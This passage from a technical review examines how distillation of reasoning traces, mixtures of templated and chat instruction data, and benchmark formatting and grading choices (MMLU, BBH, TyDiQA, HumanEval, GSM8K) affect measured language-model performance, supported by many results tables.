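Li and colleagues then damaged the 4,600 traces in various ways and trained a new model on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
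| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

The researchers conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters but the content of each step hardly does. The model tolerated a surprising number of errors, although the score of 2.7 shows that this tolerance has a limit. Similarly, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that models trained on incorrect traces gave the most accurate final answers in one set of question-answering tests. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested many ways of filtering out bad answers before training and found that none helped significantly.

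As in the 2023 finding, the models learned the form of the text more than its content, but here the form can help them solve problems. Trying an approach, checking it and going back can help because each new token depends on everything the model has already written, whereas a list and a confident tone don't help it work out whether REINFORCE has a critic. In reasoning, a way of writing can also be a skill, which makes style harder to separate from ability.

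Models can still copy this kind of writing without gaining its benefit. After training on shuffled traces, more than 92% of responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that the length of a reasoning model's working predicts how long people take over the same problems, but that this relationship is lost after distillation. It argues that distilled models learn to write at length without learning when length is useful. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that distilled models learn at least roughly when length is useful. Their distilled model wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on an easier test and 16,000 on AIME, while the original model wrote 684 and 825.

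Distillation can also remove useful behaviors. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model based on Qwen3-8B that backtracked about 12 times per thousand tokens before distillation. After training on 40,000 traces from the larger model Kimi K3 that rarely contained backtracking, it backtracked about 0.3 times per thousand tokens.

### The part played by the base model

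The 17,000 R1 examples that Li and colleagues used are a public dataset called Bespoke-Stratos. Guha and colleagues report that a 7B Qwen model trained on it scored 14.3 on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.0 without that training. The data helped the 32B model solve 12 more problems but did not improve the 7B model's score on this test.

Guha and colleagues' own 7B models improved with more data, scoring 29.3 after 114,000 examples, 60.7 after a million and 69.0 after 1.2 million. They also improved the choice of questions and other parts of the method, so quantity doesn't account for the whole increase. Still, the increase contrasts clearly with the flat results from 2023. They set AIME 2025 aside until they had finished designing the dataset, and the final model scored 53.3 on it, up from 8.0.

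Stronger teacher models didn't always produce better students. QwQ-32B scored lower than R1 on the benchmarks, but models trained on its reasoning traces outperformed those trained on R1's. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites work in which small models struggled to learn from stronger models' traces, even when the traces were correct.

Researchers disagree about whether distillation gives a model new abilities or draws out ones it already has. Li and colleagues found that distilled models did about as well with one attempt per problem as the original models did with 2 to 16, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This suggests that the original models already had much of the ability. Schulman's view of fine-tuning is similar, but it concerns knowledge rather than problem solving.

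*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports evidence that distillation gave DeepSeek's 7B model new abilities. The distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model on pass@k, even at 256 attempts. If it had only learned to find sooner what the base model would find eventually, the base model should have caught up given enough attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes such gains to new knowledge rather than new patterns of reasoning. It compares DeepSeek's model with one trained only on a teacher's responses to questions that the base model could already answer in some of its attempts. DeepSeek's training data had no such restriction, but the paper describes it only as likely to contain substantial new knowledge, so the explanation remains uncertain.

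### Factual recall after distillation

Distillation doesn't seem to add much of the kind of knowledge that Natural Questions tests. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested distilled models on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions. SimpleQA's questions are harder and were chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong. An LLM judge graded the answers and could accept different wordings, so long answers were less of a problem than under exact match. The table compares these results with DeepSeek's AIME scores for the same distilled models.

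| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA, before and after | TriviaQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

The average of the two factual scores fell for all four models and for a fifth, Qwen3-14B. Most of the drops were small, but the Llama 8B model's average fell by almost 10 points while the model became good at contest mathematics.

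Long reasoning doesn't have to reduce factual accuracy. R1, which was trained with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, beat DeepSeek's non-reasoning model V3 on both tests. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (October 2026) cautions that such comparisons don't isolate the cause, because the data, rewards and training method change together.

Results were mixed on tests that combine knowledge with reasoning. Guha and colleagues' final 7B model rose from 24.6 to 53.7 on GPQA Diamond but fell from 12.7 to 10.2 on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. GPQA scores also depend heavily on the test setup. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's distilled 7B model at 33.2, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1.

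The 2023 conclusion therefore still holds for factual recall, which imitation does little to improve. The base model also still matters, since the same 17,000 examples greatly raised a 32B model's AIME score but left a 7B model's unchanged. The claim that closing a gap in ability takes either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or a better base model failed for mathematics, where a modest number of long traces brought a capable base model much closer to its teacher. The Berkeley group's success with NQ-Synthetic was an early sign that imitation works better when the data concentrate on one skill.

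DeepSeek, Li and colleagues, and Guha and colleagues all relied on automatic tests of their distilled models, so their results can't settle whether the crowd workers of 2023 mistook style for accuracy.

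## Training on templated and chat data together

When a model is trained on a single dataset, a low benchmark score or preference rating may only reflect what that dataset lacked. Training on several kinds of data tests whether one model can do well on both measures. In the Tülu study, models trained on the two mixtures scored higher on the benchmarks but won fewer comparisons than the model trained on ShareGPT alone. In other experiments, the drop in preference was smaller, and in some there was none.

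### Adding templated data to general instructions

In *Demystifying Instruction Mixing* (December 2023, originally titled *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on every combination of three datasets: P3 for templated data, Alpaca for general instructions and CodeAlpaca for programming tasks. They drew 20,000 examples from each dataset, so a mixture of two had 40,000, and adding P3 did not reduce the amount of other data.

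The benchmark average covers six zero-shot multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. For the chat score, GPT-4 rated responses to 1,180 prompts on eight qualities, such as factuality, completeness and readability, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100. HumanEval scores are pass@1.

| Training data | Benchmarks, 7B | Benchmarks, 13B | HumanEval, 7B | HumanEval, 13B | Chat, 7B | Chat, 13B |
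|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-2) | 54.6 | 58.8 | 13.7 | 15.4 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 61.0 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.2 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 56.1 | 59.5 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| CodeAlpaca and P3 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
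| All three | 57.1 | 61.0 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

Training on P3 alone gave the best benchmark average of the three datasets and by far the worst chat score. At 13B, P3 led Alpaca by only 0.2 points on benchmarks and trailed it by 16 on chat. The 13B model trained only on P3 also lost nearly all of its ability to write working programs.

Adding P3 to Alpaca lowered the chat score by 2.4 points at 7B and 3.0 at 13B. The benchmark average rose by less than 0.1 points at either size, too little to make up for the loss. Within that average, MMLU rose by 1.7 and 3.3 points, while HellaSwag and RACE, a reading-comprehension test, each fell by between 1.6 and 2.9. Looking only at MMLU would therefore have suggested that the model had gained knowledge while getting worse at chat.

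Adding P3 to CodeAlpaca produced a clearer trade-off. At 7B, the benchmark average rose by 1.8 points and the chat score fell by 3.2; at 13B, the benchmark average rose by 1.2 points and the chat score fell by 4.2. The paper's summary figures for the harm from P3, 2.8 and 3.6 points, are averages of the Alpaca and CodeAlpaca cases.

Adding Alpaca to P3 raised the chat score by 12.4 points at 7B and 13.2 at 13B, and lowered the benchmark average by 1.2 and 0.2 points. An even mixture closed more than four-fifths of the chat gap between P3 and Alpaca. A templated model's weakness in chat seems to come mostly from training on no other kind of response, and much less from the templated examples themselves.

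Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained the 7B model on 20,000 Alpaca examples with varying amounts of specialised data. Scores on both the NLP and the coding benchmarks peaked when there was 1.5 times as much specialised data as Alpaca data. They reported only benchmark scores for this experiment, so it can't show how much P3 can be added before chat quality declines.

### How much chat data each score needs

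Zheng and colleagues varied the quantity of chat data instead. They started with 125,000 cleaned ShareGPT conversations and split the long ones, which gave 257,000 training sequences. They trained one version of Vicuna-7B on all of them, another on only the first exchange of each, and a third on about 3,000 conversations. To choose those 3,000, they took the conversations with at least three GPT-4 responses, sorted them into 3,000 clusters and kept the most central one from each.

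In the table, MMLU prompts had five worked examples, TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice version of the test, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 35.2 | 22% | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4M | 40.1 | 26% | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8M | 37.3 | 32% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first exchanges | 184M | 44.1 | 30% | 6.04 |
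| Vicuna-7B, all | 370M | 47.1 | 32% | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | – | 47.0 | 26% | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4M | 48.1 | 30% | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-13B, all | 370M | 52.1 | 35% | 6.39 |

The 3,000 selected conversations produced 98% of the full dataset's MT-Bench gain but only 18% of its MMLU gain. GPT-4's ratings had stopped rising by that size, while MMLU kept improving as the data grew. TruthfulQA followed the same pattern as the ratings, as it did in the Tülu study, and its highest 7B score came from the smallest dataset. Training on full conversations, which include follow-up questions, did not improve MT-Bench scores over training on first exchanges, even though half of the MT-Bench score comes from follow-ups.

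A large MT-Bench gain with little change in MMLU can result from a small dataset rather than from the use of conversations. Vicuna-7B, trained on all of ShareGPT, scored 47.1 on MMLU, compared with 44.5 for the 7B model trained on FLAN v2 in the QLoRA study. The two groups trained their models differently, so this doesn't establish that ShareGPT is the better dataset for MMLU, but it shows that chat data can raise the score by as much as templated data. Like the Tülu results, it conflicts with the flat MMLU scores that Gudibande and colleagues reported.

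Alpaca and the selected conversations contain almost the same number of tokens, but Alpaca has 52,000 responses averaging 65 tokens, while the selected set has far fewer, averaging 343. At 7B, Alpaca raised MMLU by 4.9 points and MT-Bench by 1.8, whereas the selected conversations raised MMLU by 2.1 and MT-Bench by 3.2. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small, high-quality set can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers. However, the selected responses differ from Alpaca's in source as well as length, because GPT-4 wrote them and also judged the results.

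The early plateau helps when designing a mixture. If a few thousand conversations are enough to reach most of the judged score, there is plenty of room for data that improve other skills.

### A templated model trained further on generated instructions

The two kinds of data can also be used one after the other. *InstructEval* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that show the effect of this order. Flan-T5 is T5, an older Google model, trained on the FLAN collection. Flan-Alpaca is Flan-T5 trained further on Alpaca's instructions, although the paper's overview lists its base as T5.

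The researchers wrote 200 prompts for essays, business documents, explanations and creative pieces, and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 for relevance and coherence. They also used HHH, a test in which a model reads a dialogue and picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses. CRASS is a multiple-choice test of reasoning about what would have happened if events had gone differently.

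| Test | T5 | Flan-T5 | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.2 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 49.7 | 70.0 |
| BBH | 30.3 | 43.9 | 23.3 | 37.1 | 49.5 |
| DROP | 17.5 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 32.9 | 64.1 |
| CRASS | 33.6 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 60.9 | 90.5 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 48.1 |
| Mean of the five | 21.3 | 50.8 | 45.3 | 39.2 | 64.5 |
| Writing, relevance | – | 2.58 | 3.51 | – | 3.78 |
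| Writing, coherence | – | 3.15 | 3.46 | – | 3.93 |
| HHH | 52.5 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 65.9 | 86.6 |

The second round of training raised the relevance score of Flan-Alpaca's writing by almost one point and lowered its mean benchmark score by 5.5 points. About three-quarters of that loss came from BBH, where Flan-Alpaca scored lower than T5 itself. On MMLU, it kept 88% of the gain from FLAN.

Losses like the one on BBH are a known risk of training in stages. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that a model taught several skills in sequence risks "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of what it learned earlier. But BBH scores also depend on giving answers in the expected form, so the lower score could mean that Flan-Alpaca had forgotten how to solve the problems or only how to present the answers.

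The sample responses help explain Flan-T5's low writing scores. Asked to assess the view that ethical concerns should not constrain research, ChatGPT wrote a multi-paragraph essay and got 4 for both relevance and coherence. Flan-T5 wrote two sentences about the state's duty to protect the public and got 2 for relevance and 3 for coherence. Flan-Alpaca wrote one muddled paragraph that at least described two sides, and got 3 for both. The scoring could also be lenient. StableVicuna, a version of Vicuna trained with human feedback, answered the question, then invented and answered another about genetically modified food, and still got 4 for coherence.

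StableVicuna's published writing scores are best left out of the comparison, because seven of its eight category scores are identical to those of Dolly V2, an unrelated model. One row was probably copied by mistake.

Flan-T5 did much better on HHH, which tests whether a model can pick the response people would prefer, than the quality of its writing would suggest. It beat Vicuna-13B by almost 11 points. The two models have different bases, so the lead may have little to do with their instruction data, but T5 scored close to chance before it was trained on FLAN. Templated training evidently made the model better at recognising a good response without teaching it to write one.

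Chia and colleagues originally called the quality of instruction data "the most crucial factor" in performance, but the published version, *INSTRUCTEVAL* (2024), calls it "a crucial factor". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since T5 gained the most, and it started at chance level on MMLU and had the most room to improve.

### Later open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI has kept FLAN in its training data since the original Tülu but has greatly reduced its share. Templated data made up 41% of the 2023 mixture. In *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), FLAN v2 made up 89,982 of the 939,344 supervised examples, or just under 10%. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses almost exactly the same number of FLAN examples, but they are only 4% of its 2.15 million supervised examples.

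Lambert and colleagues dropped ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to let their conversations be used for training. They replaced it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots. *Olmo 3* uses about 302,000 WildChat conversations. Much of the remaining data in both training sets targets particular skills, such as mathematics, programming and following precise instructions.

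Lambert and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model on the Tülu 3 data without WildChat. They measured preference with AlpacaEval 2, a later version of AlpacaEval with a stronger comparison model and a correction for length. Removing WildChat lowered the win rate from 12.4% to 7.5%. It also lowered nine of the other eleven scores, including MMLU (62.1 to 61.0), BBH (67.9 to 65.6) and DROP (61.3 to 59.3). Only safety and MATH, a set of competition problems, improved. The average of all twelve scores fell by 1.2 points, while repeating the full training with five random seeds changed it by only 0.3. Chat data therefore helped with most of the academic tests as well, although removing WildChat also cut the training data by about a tenth.

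Removing the mathematics data instead lowered the GSM8K score by 12 points and the win rate by only 0.4, so training on mathematics had not reduced preference for the model. None of these tests removed FLAN v2.

Before settling on a mixture, *Olmo 3* added one kind of data at a time to a base mix of 100,000 examples and trained an earlier model, OLMo 2, on each version.

| Training data | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
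|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 50.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 |
| Base mix and FLAN | 51.9 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 21.3 | 5.8 |
| Base mix and WildChat | 51.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| Base mix and mathematics | 49.9 | 23.9 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 |

Adding FLAN improved BBH and GSM8K without changing the AlpacaEval score. Adding WildChat more than tripled the AlpacaEval score without lowering any of the four benchmarks shown. Both raised MMLU by the same amount. The worst conflict in the table is between two benchmarks. Adding mathematics data raised GSM8K by almost 10 points but lowered BBH by more than 5.

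This is the most direct evidence that a model can gain on both kinds of score. But the base mix scored only 5.8 on AlpacaEval, so adding FLAN could not have lowered that score much. The experiment doesn't show how FLAN would affect a model that already wins 19% of its comparisons.

Both recipes also add a stage that the 2023 comparisons lacked. After supervised training, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. For the 70B version of Tülu 3, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.3% to 49.6% and MMLU from 78.9 to 83.3. DROP fell by 3 points and PopQA, a test of factual recall, by 2. This preference training raised most of the benchmark scores, unlike InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, which lowered its scores on several benchmarks.

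A trade-off does appear in *Olmo 3*, but in the last stage of training, which is reinforcement learning largely on problems with checkable answers. This stage raised the 32B model's AIME 2025 score from 23.3 to 57.9 and lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 69.7% to 59.8%. The 7B model's win rate fell by 2.4 points. Templated data are an unlikely cause, because the prompts for this stage don't include FLAN and nearly 30% of them are general chat. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, since the equivalent stage in *Tülu 3* left the 70B model's win rate almost unchanged.

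### Data type, response format or proportions

CodeAlpaca contains only programming tasks, but models trained on it scored within about 3 points of those trained on Alpaca on chat. Models trained on P3, which covers question answering, summarisation and several other tasks, scored 15 to 16 points below the Alpaca models. This suggests that the range of tasks was not the main reason for P3's poor chat scores. CodeAlpaca's responses are about as long as Alpaca's, while many of P3's are a single label or phrase.

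GPT-4's ratings of individual qualities also suggest that the form of the responses mattered. At 7B, the P3 and Alpaca models were almost level on logical correctness, at 47.2 and 47.6, but the P3 model was about 20 points behind on insight and completeness and 24 behind on readability. Although its responses were short, it was also rated 13 points lower on conciseness. Format may not explain the whole gap, because the P3 model was also 15 points behind on factuality, and at 13B it trailed by 4 points on logical correctness.

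How much this affects a mixture probably depends on its share of templated data. That share has fallen from 41% to 4% in the institute's recipes, and their developers no longer report that academic tasks hurt the models' results in the comparisons. But the base models, chat data and later training stages also changed over the same period, and no experiment described here varied the templated share in small steps while measuring preferences.

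Research on mixtures shows more generally that broad labels such as "academic" and "chat" predict little about the results of training. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, generated eight types of task from the same neuroscience papers and trained models on many combinations, always with 6,000 examples in total. For Qwen3-32B, the types in a mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on a task left out of training, while the number of types explained 11%. One type could undo the benefit of the rest. Training on all seven other types in equal parts gave 22% accuracy on questions that combine several facts, barely above the untuned model's 20%. Dropping three of the seven, including critiques of research methods, raised accuracy to 34%.

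They also found that training on one task can help with another even when the reverse is not true. Training on definitions improved accuracy on the multi-fact questions, but training on those questions reduced accuracy on definitions. Their study did not measure preference, but the P3 experiment showed a similar asymmetry. Adding Alpaca data helped a P3 model's chat score far more than adding P3 data helped an Alpaca model's benchmark average.

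A cleaner test of format would keep the templated tasks but replace their short answers with full responses. The newer recipes, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, do something similar in preference training. Tülu 3 reuses 12,141 FLAN prompts and Olmo 3 reuses 16,120, both with responses from chat models. These prompts are a small part of each preference dataset, so the final scores don't show their separate effect.

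## What the benchmark scores measured

Wang and colleagues labelled each benchmark in the Tülu study by the ability it was meant to test: factual knowledge for MMLU, reasoning for GSM8K and BBH, multilingual ability for TyDiQA and coding for HumanEval. Whether these labels are accurate is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A model's score depends on its knowledge and abilities, but also on whether its answers are in the expected format, how much it was trained on similar tasks, and how its answers are scored.

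In the Tülu study, Wang and colleagues ran most of their benchmarks in two versions and published both sets of scores in an appendix. Both versions used the same model and questions, so any difference between the two scores came from the prompt or the grading.

### MMLU with and without worked examples

The study's main table gives MMLU scores for 13B models prompted with no worked examples. Adding five worked examples to the prompt changes the results considerably.

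| Training data | No examples | Gain over LLaMA | Five examples | Gain over LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-13B) | 42.3 | – | 46.4 | – |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 8.3 | 51.2 | 4.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 7.4 | 50.3 | 3.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 7.0 | 47.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 4.6 | 47.1 | 0.7 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 3.3 | 45.1 | −1.3 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 1.0 | 36.7 | −9.7 |

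Tuning on eleven of the twelve datasets raised LLaMA's score when the prompt had no examples, but only five of the datasets raised it when the prompt had five examples. Untuned LLaMA gained 4.1 points from the examples, and no tuned model gained more than 1.9. Five examples can't have taught LLaMA much law or chemistry, but they could show it how to answer by picking one of the listed options. About two-fifths of FLAN V2's gain and four-fifths of ShareGPT's disappear once the untuned model is also shown the examples.

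The examples also lowered some tuned models' scores. The Open Assistant model lost 6.6 points, even though only the prompt had changed. An experiment by Longpre and colleagues suggests why. They trained a 3B version of T5 on the FLAN collection, then repeated the training without the prompts that contain worked examples. The second model scored lower on MMLU than the first, by 47.3 to 50.3 when the test prompts had no examples and by 38.7 to 52.4 when they did. A model apparently needs practice with lists of solved questions to use them well. FLAN provides that practice and ordinary chat mostly doesn't, so MMLU isn't neutral between the two kinds of data, with or without examples in the prompt.

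The number of examples in the prompt also helps explain why studies disagree about ShareGPT. The Berkeley group found that similar data produced no gain on MMLU, while the main Tülu table shows a 7-point gain. If the Berkeley group used five examples, the usual setting for MMLU, the comparable Tülu gain is 1.3 points. For the 65B model, ShareGPT training raised the score by 2.6 points without examples and lowered it by 0.5 points with them.

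But this can't be the whole explanation. At 7B, the ShareGPT model in the Tülu study still gained 5.7 points with five examples. Zheng and colleagues, who also used five examples, found gains of 11.9 points at 7B and 5.1 at 13B. Their larger training set doesn't fully explain these gains. Training on 184 million tokens, not many more than the Berkeley group's 150 million, still raised their 7B score by 8.9 points. Some other difference in the data or training must also matter, but the published results don't show what it is.

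### Two collapses on BBH

For BBH, Wang and colleagues used three worked examples in every prompt. Each example gave only the answer in the direct version, and written reasoning before the answer in the chain-of-thought version.

| Training data | Direct, 7B | Direct, 13B | Chain of thought, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA) | 32.2 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| FLAN V2 | 34.4 | 41.7 | 40.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 37.4 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
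| ShareGPT | 9.7 | 23.1 | 40.4 |

The 7B model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions provides the clearest evidence that these sharp drops in score aren't losses of reasoning ability. It scored 37.4 when prompted to answer directly, 5 points above untuned LLaMA, but only 3.3 on the same questions with chain-of-thought prompts.

For the chain-of-thought version, the grading program takes the word after "So the answer is", or the whole response if that phrase is missing. The model probably wrote a sentence or two without the phrase, which would fail even if it contained the right answer. Skipping the reasoning and answering as in the direct version wouldn't explain the fall, because a correct answer on its own would still pass. Wang and colleagues don't explain the fall, so this is a guess.

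A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a share $f$ of the responses is in a form the program can grade, and a share $a$ of those is correct, the score is $f \times a$. If the 7B model reasoned as well as it did on the direct version, $a$ is 0.374, and a score of 3.3% means that the program could grade only about 9% of the responses ($f \approx 0.09$).

The direct version doesn't require the phrase, so its absence can't explain why the 13B model's score also collapsed there. Longpre and colleagues saw a similar problem with a different base model, T5. After training on Super-NaturalInstructions, it scored 10.4 on direct BBH without examples and 15.6 with them, compared with 26.0 and 30.8 after training on an extended version of P3. They cite another group's view that Super-NaturalInstructions' unusual input format and instruction design limit how well training on it carries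 over to other tasks.

ShareGPT's low scores come from the opposite setting, where the examples called for a bare answer. The 13B model fell 14 points behind untuned LLaMA there, but the two were level when the model could write out its reasoning. It was trained on responses averaging 358 tokens, so it probably explained its answers anyway, and the explanations then failed exact match. If the ShareGPT models could answer as many questions as LLaMA, the same calculation implies that about 62% of responses were gradable at 13B and 30% at 7B. The 30B version did not have this problem and scored 42.2 against LLaMA's 41.4. Neither did the 13B model trained on GPT4-Alpaca, which scored 38.2 even though its training responses were fairly long. Long training responses make the failure more likely but not certain.

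Whether BBH agrees with GPT-4's preferences also depends on which version is used. Among the nine datasets that aren't templated, the rank correlation with the win rate is 0.93 for the chain-of-thought score and 0.04 for the direct score. ShareGPT, which has the highest win rate, ranks first on the chain-of-thought version and last on the direct version.

Written reasoning changes the form of an answer, but it can also make the answer more accurate. GPT-4 scored 50.9 on BBH when answering directly and 88.0 with chain of thought, and its GSM8K score rose from 35.0 to 92.5. The chain-of-thought version is therefore the better guide to what a chat model can do for someone who lets it work through a problem, if the grading program can find the answer in the model's response.

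### Long answers under F1, exact match and pass@k

Extra words lower the F1 score on TyDiQA. A correct two-word answer inside a ten-word sentence scores 33 out of 100, so a model that understood every passage but always answered this way would average 33. The 13B ShareGPT model scored 30.5, and untuned LLaMA scored 43.2.

ChatGPT's result on TyDiQA is good evidence that this matters. ChatGPT beat untuned LLaMA-65B by 8 to 42 points on the other four capability benchmarks but lost to it on TyDiQA, 51.9 to 56.8. The 13B model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions came within 2 points of ChatGPT on TyDiQA. ChatGPT probably wasn't that much worse at reading than at the other benchmarks' tasks.

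Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are a closer comparison because they differ only in their responses. Training on GPT-4's longer responses raised the 13B model's scores on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and HumanEval, but lowered its TyDiQA score from 31.1 to 23.5. Across all twelve datasets, longer training responses tended to go with lower TyDiQA scores (rank correlation −0.61), though the correlation is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

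There may still have been a real loss of multilingual ability, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Checking whether each response contained the reference answer, even alongside other text, would help settle this. It would also help explain why LLaMA's exact-match score on Natural Questions fell after it was trained to imitate ChatGPT.

TyDiQA also has a version without the passage, so the model has to recall the answer. Super-NaturalInstructions raised LLaMA-13B's score by 7 points with the passage but lowered it from 11.5 to 9.6 without it. FLAN V2 raised the score by 4 points with the passage and left it almost unchanged at 11.4 without it. Templated training evidently helped the model pick a short answer out of a text, which many of the training tasks require, but didn't help it recall more.

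HumanEval results depended on how many attempts the model was given. The main table reports pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and ShareGPT raised LLaMA-13B's score from 28.6 to 34.1. On pass@1, the score hardly moved, from 16.2 to 16.1. GPT4-Alpaca had the best pass@10 of the twelve, 36.6, but its pass@1 of 15.1 was slightly below untuned LLaMA's. Only Code-Alpaca clearly improved pass@1, to 21.3. Pass@10 was also measured at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. Chat data seem to have helped over ten varied attempts but not on a single attempt, which is what a user gets from asking once.

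This choice barely changes the order of the datasets. The rank correlation with the win rate is 0.85 for both scores, and FLAN V2 lowers both. HumanEval's agreement with GPT-4 is therefore more robust than BBH's.

### Practice on GSM8K and MMLU

Training on the CoT dataset raised the model's GSM8K score to 40.0, by far the largest benchmark gain from any single dataset in the Tülu study. Part of that gain may come from training on similar problems. Longpre and colleagues, whose collection supplied the CoT data, call MMLU and BBH "held-out", meaning that they kept those tests out of the training data. They list GSM8K in a separate group of five chain-of-thought tests, which they don't describe as held out. This suggests that the training data may include GSM8K's training problems, though their paper refers readers elsewhere for details of the collection.

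If so, the score of 40.0 comes partly from practice on problems of the same style and difficulty as the test. The test questions would still be new, so this wouldn't be cheating, but the score would be a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of mathematics.

Training a model to write out its reasoning can help it with other tasks. When Longpre and colleagues removed the chain-of-thought data from FLAN, T5's score on the chain-of-thought version of BBH fell from 33.9 to 18.2 without worked examples, and from 35.2 to 12.0 with them. BBH was held out of training, so T5 must have learned something more general from the data. It may have learned how to reason, or how to end its reasoning with an answer the scoring program can find. In the Tülu study, training LLaMA on chain-of-thought data raised its score on the same version of BBH by only 2.6 points, perhaps because untuned LLaMA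 could already follow the format of the examples.

Super-NaturalInstructions is a more serious worry because it contains tasks taken from MMLU. Longpre and colleagues removed those tasks before adding the dataset to FLAN. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they did the same when they trained a model on Super-NaturalInstructions alone. Leaked questions could have contributed to that model's 7.4-point gain on MMLU, but they aren't needed to explain it, since FLAN V2 gave a slightly larger gain.

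### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this kind of practice can matter. They distinguish training on the test questions, which everyone regards as a violation, from using knowledge of the test's task to choose training data, which they treat as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The second practice includes adding instruction data to pretraining and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

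They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, divided by whether their developers had trained them before or after November 2023. They fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The number of interest is $\theta$, the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

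The researchers adjusted for differences in preparation by fine-tuning every model on the same data before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' leads on both benchmarks shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained much more from the extra training than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar practice.

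Another test separated knowledge from skill at multiple choice. In a cloze evaluation, the model isn't shown the options, and the evaluator takes as its answer the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method on ARC, a set of school science questions, or on HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points respectively. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers switched it from multiple choice to cloze. Newer models had therefore become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily know more.

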